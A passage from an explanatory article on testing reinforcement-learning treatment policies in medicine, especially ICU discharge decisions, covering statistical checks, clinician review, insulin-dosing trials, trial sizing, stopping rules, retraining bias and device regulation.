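Overall, the policy looks safer than the clinicians. Among the sickest patients, it makes nine times as many risky discharges. Festor and colleagues compare two rates with

$$z = \frac{\hat p_{\text{policy}} - \hat p_{\text{clinicians}}}{\sqrt{2\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}}$$

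where $N$ is the number of patients at risk and $\hat p$ is the average of the two rates. For the sickest group $z$ is 3.7, far beyond the 1.96 that marks significance at the 5% level. The formula treats the two rates as coming from separate patients, although they come from the same ones. If one patient is on both lists, the policy alone would discharge 17 and the clinicians alone discharged one. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 7,000 times.

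Clinicians then read the records of all 18 patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes a tool for this kind of work, the AI Clinician Explorer, which displays a sepsis patient's history alongside the policy's recommendations. Clinicians had kept 17 of the 18 in intensive care, so the records show what happened next. Eight needed vasopressors again within a day, and three of those died in the unit. Four had received only a single small dose during a procedure, so the test was too broad in including them. The other six recovered without trouble.

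The builders should also read the records of the two patients whom clinicians discharged. If one went home to die and the other went to a step-down unit, the clinicians' 1.3% rate overstates how often they took this risk. Their rate is a useful comparison, but a policy that matches it isn't necessarily safe, because it may recommend discharging different patients.

The eight patients are a good reason to change the policy. The builders could add the hours since the last vasopressor dose to the state, or block discharge for 24 hours in patients with a score of 9 or more. Blocking is more certain to work, but the policy may recommend discharge in the next window. The builders should therefore repeat the test with limits of 12, 36 and 48 hours, and rerun all the other tests after each change. They should also test the final policy on patients whose records they haven't used to fix it.

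### Hazards nobody listed

These tests find only the hazards that someone thought to include. Festor and colleagues name several that their four scenarios omit, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. A policy could pass every test in the discharge table and still recommend discharging a patient whose kidneys are failing.

Reviewing a model's surprising recommendations can uncover unlisted hazards. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) look for cases where a sepsis model recommends unexpectedly aggressive treatment or predicts a surprisingly good outcome. Clinicians then compare the patient's simulated course with what happened in the hospital. The researchers found that the model was biased towards discharge and predicted that patients would leave without first coming off vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. It also tended to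 recommend high vasopressor doses, possibly because few patients had received them.

For a discharge policy, the builders could have clinicians review the sickest patients with the lowest predicted risk of failure, and everyone who died within two days of a recommended discharge. They can add a random sample, which doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what might go wrong. If clinicians review 100 randomly chosen recommendations and find nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as 3%. Clinicians can also miss a danger that isn't in the records.

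## Testing the policy on the ward

Even if a policy passes every check on old records, those checks can't show how clinicians will respond to its advice or how much extra work it will cause. An alert system for acute kidney injury did well on past data but made outcomes worse in use, according to Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*.

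Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence for a policy in six rungs. The first four use past records to assess whether the decision problem makes clinical sense, whether the records can support the comparison, how well the policy is likely to do, and whether that result holds when the assumptions change. The fifth is a study on the ward, and the sixth is monitoring after launch. Zhao considers a good result on past records a useful early finding but objects when researchers describe it as an improvement in care. The ladder is one researcher's proposal, based on a narrative review, and Zhao gives no data on whether following it makes policies safer. The discharge policy of Lejarza and colleagues has reached the third rung and part of the fourth.

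### Silent running, advice and a trial

In silent running, the policy makes recommendations from live data, but staff don't see them. This shows whether laboratory results arrive in time and how often the policy disagrees with clinicians. Suppose that over three months it recommends discharge from intensive care for 200 patients whom clinicians keep for at least another day, and 12 of them need organ support again within that day. At least 6% of these recommendations were dangerous. The share could be higher, because the other 188 patients stayed well in intensive care but might not have done so on the ward.

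Silent running provides more information about the opposite disagreement, in which clinicians discharge patients whom the policy would have kept. If 24 of 300 such discharges fail, the policy would have used extra bed-days on 276 patients who did fine without them.

In the next stage, clinicians see the advice and may reject it. The hospital learns how often they accept it, how long they take to decide and which errors they catch. Without a comparison group, it can't tell whether the advice improves outcomes. Comparing accepted advice with rejected advice doesn't solve this, because clinicians choose which advice to accept. Suppose that, in the earlier bedside example, a policy recommends discharging everyone, and clinicians accept this only for the patients they would have discharged anyway. The hospital might credit the policy with those patients' 7.5% failure rate, although discharging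 everyone would have raised the rate to 25%.

A randomised trial provides a comparison group. It measures the combined effect of the policy and the clinicians who use it, a combination Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy. The result may not hold in a hospital where clinicians reject more of the advice or the wards have fewer nurses.

### An insulin policy that reached patients

The clearest example of a policy trained on records and then tested on patients comes from diabetes. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai to model how blood glucose responds to insulin. They then trained a dosing policy in that model, and also trained it to imitate clinicians so that its doses stayed within a reasonable range.

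The researchers tested the policy in three steps. On 40 past cases, its insulin doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. Specialists then judged its advice at the bedside of 20 patients. Finally, 16 patients received insulin under its guidance for five days, and doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low glucose. The trial had no control group, and patients admitted for poor glucose control would probably have improved under any specialist's care.

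*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a subsequent randomised trial, which assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to five days of insulin dosing guided by the system or set by senior physicians. The system appears to be a version of the same policy, since the two research teams overlap and the trial report describes a similar earlier study. But a later review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, describes it only as "machine learning-driven", so the link to reinforcement learning isn't certain.

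Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the senior physicians. The difference of 2.7 percentage points had a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided in advance to count the system as no worse than the physicians if the whole interval was above −6, so it met that standard. Because the interval includes zero, the result doesn't show that the system was better.

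Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so the trial tested its doses almost directly but provides little evidence on whether doctors would catch bad ones. The three physicians who set the doses in the control group were also authors of the paper, and only the patients were unaware of who was in which group. Nobody in either group had a glucose level below 40 mg/dL, but with only 75 patients in the system's group, that result is consistent with a true risk of up to about 4%. The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, who are common in intensive care.

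Other policies were at earlier stages when their developers described them. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy for diuretics on past records from one hospital. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* says doctors should not yet use its policy for treating a stomach infection to make real decisions. News coverage can blur these stages. The CHEST Physician headline *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* implies that a policy for a blood-pressure drug saved lives, although the article notes that no randomised trial has identified the best time to start the drug.

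None of these studies concerned discharge. The insulin trials are encouraging for drug dosing, where doctors can measure the response within hours and correct the next dose. A failed discharge may take days to become apparent, and by then the patient is under another team's care.

### Clinicians as a safeguard

Developers often argue that a dangerous recommendation will do no harm because a clinician makes the final decision. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested this argument with 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated unit, with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug, first without advice and then with it. The researchers had invented the advice, which was safe for four patients and an extreme overdose or underdose for the other two.

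The doctors said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out (95% interval 75% to 91%). They said they would also stop 29% of the 152 safe ones. Counting requests for a senior opinion raises the first figure to 92%, though the increase could be due to chance. The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, which doesn't include those requests, so the doctors look better at telling unsafe recommendations from safe ones than they were.

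Some other results are less reassuring. The researchers found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice in how far doctors moved their own doses towards it. A doctor may therefore refuse to let a machine give a dose and still be influenced by its advice. The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data glanced at unsafe advice 37% more often than at safe advice, but they didn't look more at the software's explanations or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong.

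Suppose a discharge policy recommends 1,000 discharges, 50 of them unsafe. If clinicians performed as they did in the simulation, eight or nine unsafe discharges would go ahead, and clinicians would block about 276 safe ones. If they blocked only 60% of the unsafe discharges, 20 would go ahead.

The figure could plausibly be lower for discharge when beds are short. The doctors in the simulation had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the software on patients. The errors they faced were chosen to be extreme, whereas an unsafe discharge may look like any other transfer. When an emergency patient is waiting for a bed, advice to discharge also supports what staff already want to do. Scripted arguments from the nurse changed doctors' minds only 5% of the time in the simulation, but the nurse could not cite a waiting patient. Before relying on clinicians to catch errors, a hospital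 could run the same experiment for discharge, with a call from the bed manager in half the sessions.

### How many discharges a trial needs

The insulin trial could be small because its main outcome was a continuous measurement for each patient. A discharge either fails or doesn't, so each patient provides much less information. To compare failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of patients needed in each group is about

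$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 13% to 15%, a trial needs about 4,720 discharges in each group, or 9,440 in total. Ten units with 1,000 discharges a year each would take nearly a year to reach that total. With 149 patients, as in the insulin trial, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points.

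The trial must be much larger if the policy and the clinicians usually agree. Suppose they differ on a fifth of patients, and failures rise by two percentage points among those patients. The overall rise is then 0.4 points, and the trial needs about 112,000 discharges per group to detect it. Developers can use silent running to measure the rate of disagreement before they plan the trial.

Randomising individual patients also lets the two groups affect each other in a unit with shared beds, because discharging one patient early frees a bed for someone in the other group. Clinicians may also apply what they learn from the policy's advice to patients who are supposed to be treated without it. Randomising whole units avoids both problems but requires more patients, because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. With 500 patients per unit and a correlation of 0.01 between their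 outcomes, the trial would need about six times as many patients. Alternating each unit between periods with and without the policy can reduce this number.

As in the tests on past records, the researchers should follow every patient and count deaths in intensive care as bad outcomes. In the ward trial, follow-up should start at randomisation.

### When to stop the trial

If researchers check the results at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first difference significant at the 5% level, the risk of a false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%. A common solution is to require much stronger evidence at the early checks, such as a difference of three standard errors, and the usual 1.96 at the final check.

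The table shows this rule applied when 13% of the clinicians' discharges fail. The last two columns give each check's chance of detecting the harm if the policy's true failure rate were 15% or 20%.

| Discharges per group | Failures with clinicians alone | Stop if failures with the policy reach | Chance if true rate is 15% | Chance if true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 65 | 101 | 2% | 49% |
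| 1,000 | 130 | 179 | 4% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 260 | 328 | 12% | over 99% |
| 4,720 (end) | 614 | 680 | 80% | over 99% |

The rule would usually stop a very harmful policy early, but a rise of two points would go unnoticed until the end. A hospital that considers this too lenient could stop for harm at two standard errors. This would lower the limit after 1,000 discharges per group from 179 failures to 162, but it would also cause more false alarms.

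Counting 30-day failures is also slow. In the ten-unit trial, about 410 more patients in each group would leave intensive care while the researchers waited for the last 30-day result. The trial therefore also needs rules that take effect sooner. An independent committee could pause the trial after any unexpected death within 48 hours of a discharge that the policy recommended, and restart it only after reviewing the case. A fault in the data feed should switch off the policy's advice immediately.

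High-risk groups need their own limits. In the earlier example, frail patients made up 5% of discharges, and their failure rate rose from 10% to 30%. A trial needs only 59 frail patients per arm to detect such a large rise, but it takes about 1,180 discharges per arm to find them.

### Outcomes that disappear once the policy is in use

A hospital that adopts a policy will probably want to retrain it on newer records, but the policy will already have influenced those records. Suppose the policy estimates that frail patients who leave on day three have a 20% risk of failure, when the true risk is 8%, and it keeps them all until day six. The hospital no longer observes what happens to frail patients who leave on day three, so retraining can't correct the estimate. If the policy underestimated the risk instead, it would send these patients to the ward, and the hospital would see how many failed.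 The hospital would then discover the mistake, but only after patients had been harmed.

If a policy always discharges a group of patients early, nobody learns how much they would have gained from a longer stay. Liu, Schechtman and colleagues (2026) call this censoring bias in *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions*. Making some decisions at random could help, but they consider arbitrary experiments with discharge unethical. They propose using the natural variation between busy and quiet days instead.

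### Learning from busy and quiet days

Their discharge-up-to policy sets a target for how many patients should remain in the hospital after the day's discharges. It ranks patients by how much they would gain from staying and discharges those with the least to gain until it reaches the target. One version of the ranking uses the average fall in risk over all possible longer stays:

$$\Omega_w(\ell) = \frac{1}{J-\ell} \sum_{j=1}^{J-\ell} \big(\hat r_w(\ell) - \hat r_w(\ell+j)\big)$$

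Here $\hat r_w(\ell)$ is the estimated readmission risk for a patient of type $w$ who leaves after $\ell$ days, and $J$ is the longest stay allowed. Suppose one patient's risk is 30% today and would be 29% and 28% on the next two days, while another's is 15% today and would be 9% and 7%. The first patient scores 1.5 points and the second scores 7, so the first patient leaves before the second. A rule that discharges the patient with the lowest risk would send the second patient home first.

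The policy discharges patients earlier on busy days than on quiet ones, so similar patients stay for different lengths of time and the hospital can compare their outcomes. Liu, Schechtman and colleagues prove that if arrivals vary at random, and a few other conditions hold, every type of patient has some chance of leaving on every possible day. Retraining then eventually produces accurate risk estimates, provided the risk model has the right mathematical form. If the same number of patients arrived every day, the hospital could settle into a cycle in which one group of patients never stayed past a certain day.

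The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. It relies on days when as many patients arrive as the target allows in the whole hospital. With an average of 6.5 arrivals a day and a target of 30, the chance of such a day is about 1 in 70 billion. Less extreme days also produce early discharges, so only a simulation can show whether the policy learns fast enough to be useful.

The researchers simulated a hospital using data from general hospital patients, not intensive care patients, in Indiana from 2010 to 2017. The paper gives the number of patients as 17,947 in the main text but 26,121 in the appendix. Simulated stays lasted up to eight days, and there were 50 rounds of retraining, one every 60 days. The researchers deliberately started with a model that underestimated the risk for African American patients. They compared their policy with two others, one that discharges everyone below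 a fixed risk and one whose risk threshold depends on how full the hospital is.

By the end, the typical error in the estimated readmission risk was 9.2 percentage points with the discharge-up-to policy, 12.1 with the best fixed threshold and 12.3 with the best variable one. These averages match the 24% to 25% reduction in the abstract, but the main text gives 32%. In a simpler simulation, average errors with the fixed thresholds ranged from 1.2 to 8.3 points depending on the setting, compared with 0.6 to 1.9 points for the discharge-up-to policy.

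The policy also cut total costs by about 35% compared with the best fixed threshold, but only when a readmission counted as much as five patient-days of overcrowding. The difference between the costs reported for two readmission penalties gives the expected number of readmissions. With a target of 10 patients, which suits this low penalty, there were about 106 readmissions every 60 days, compared with 95 under the best fixed threshold and 71 when everyone stayed for eight days. The saving therefore came from less crowding, despite more readmissions. When a readmission counted as much as 125 patient-days, total costs under the discharge-up-to policy were roughly 5% to 10% higher than under the best threshold.

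Estimates improved for both Caucasian and African American patients, the two main patient groups, but the gaps between them in accuracy and readmission costs didn't narrow significantly. The groups also differed in how much risk patients could still have avoided by staying longer, and the policy reduced this gap by 38% to 63%, according to the abstract. Under the threshold policies, Caucasian patients left with more of this avoidable risk, so they gained most directly from the change. Liu, Schechtman and colleagues suggest that African American patients may benefit from fewer unnecessarily long stays, but the simulation did not measure this.

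For intensive care, the main weakness is the assumption that a patient's readmission risk doesn't depend on how busy the hospital is. If wards are also short of nurses on busy days, early discharge will look more dangerous than it would be on a quiet day. The builders could check this by recording ward staffing. With ethical approval, the hospital could also randomise a few decisions where the clinician considers both options acceptable.

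Whichever method it uses, the hospital should record each recommendation, the clinician's decision and the reason for any disagreement. Zhao recommends monitoring how often the policy chooses each action, how often clinicians override it, and the outcomes in each patient group. A large change in any of these should lead to a review, a return to the earlier version or a new trial.

### Medical device rules

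In the United States, some decision software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One of several conditions is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software. A tool that shows clinicians comparable past discharges and how many failed has a better chance of meeting this condition than a neural network that displays only "discharge". Developers should check the Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on how it applies the conditions before a trial.

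The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that recommends when a patient should leave intensive care would probably qualify. The Act requires risk management, automatic logs and human oversight for high-risk systems.
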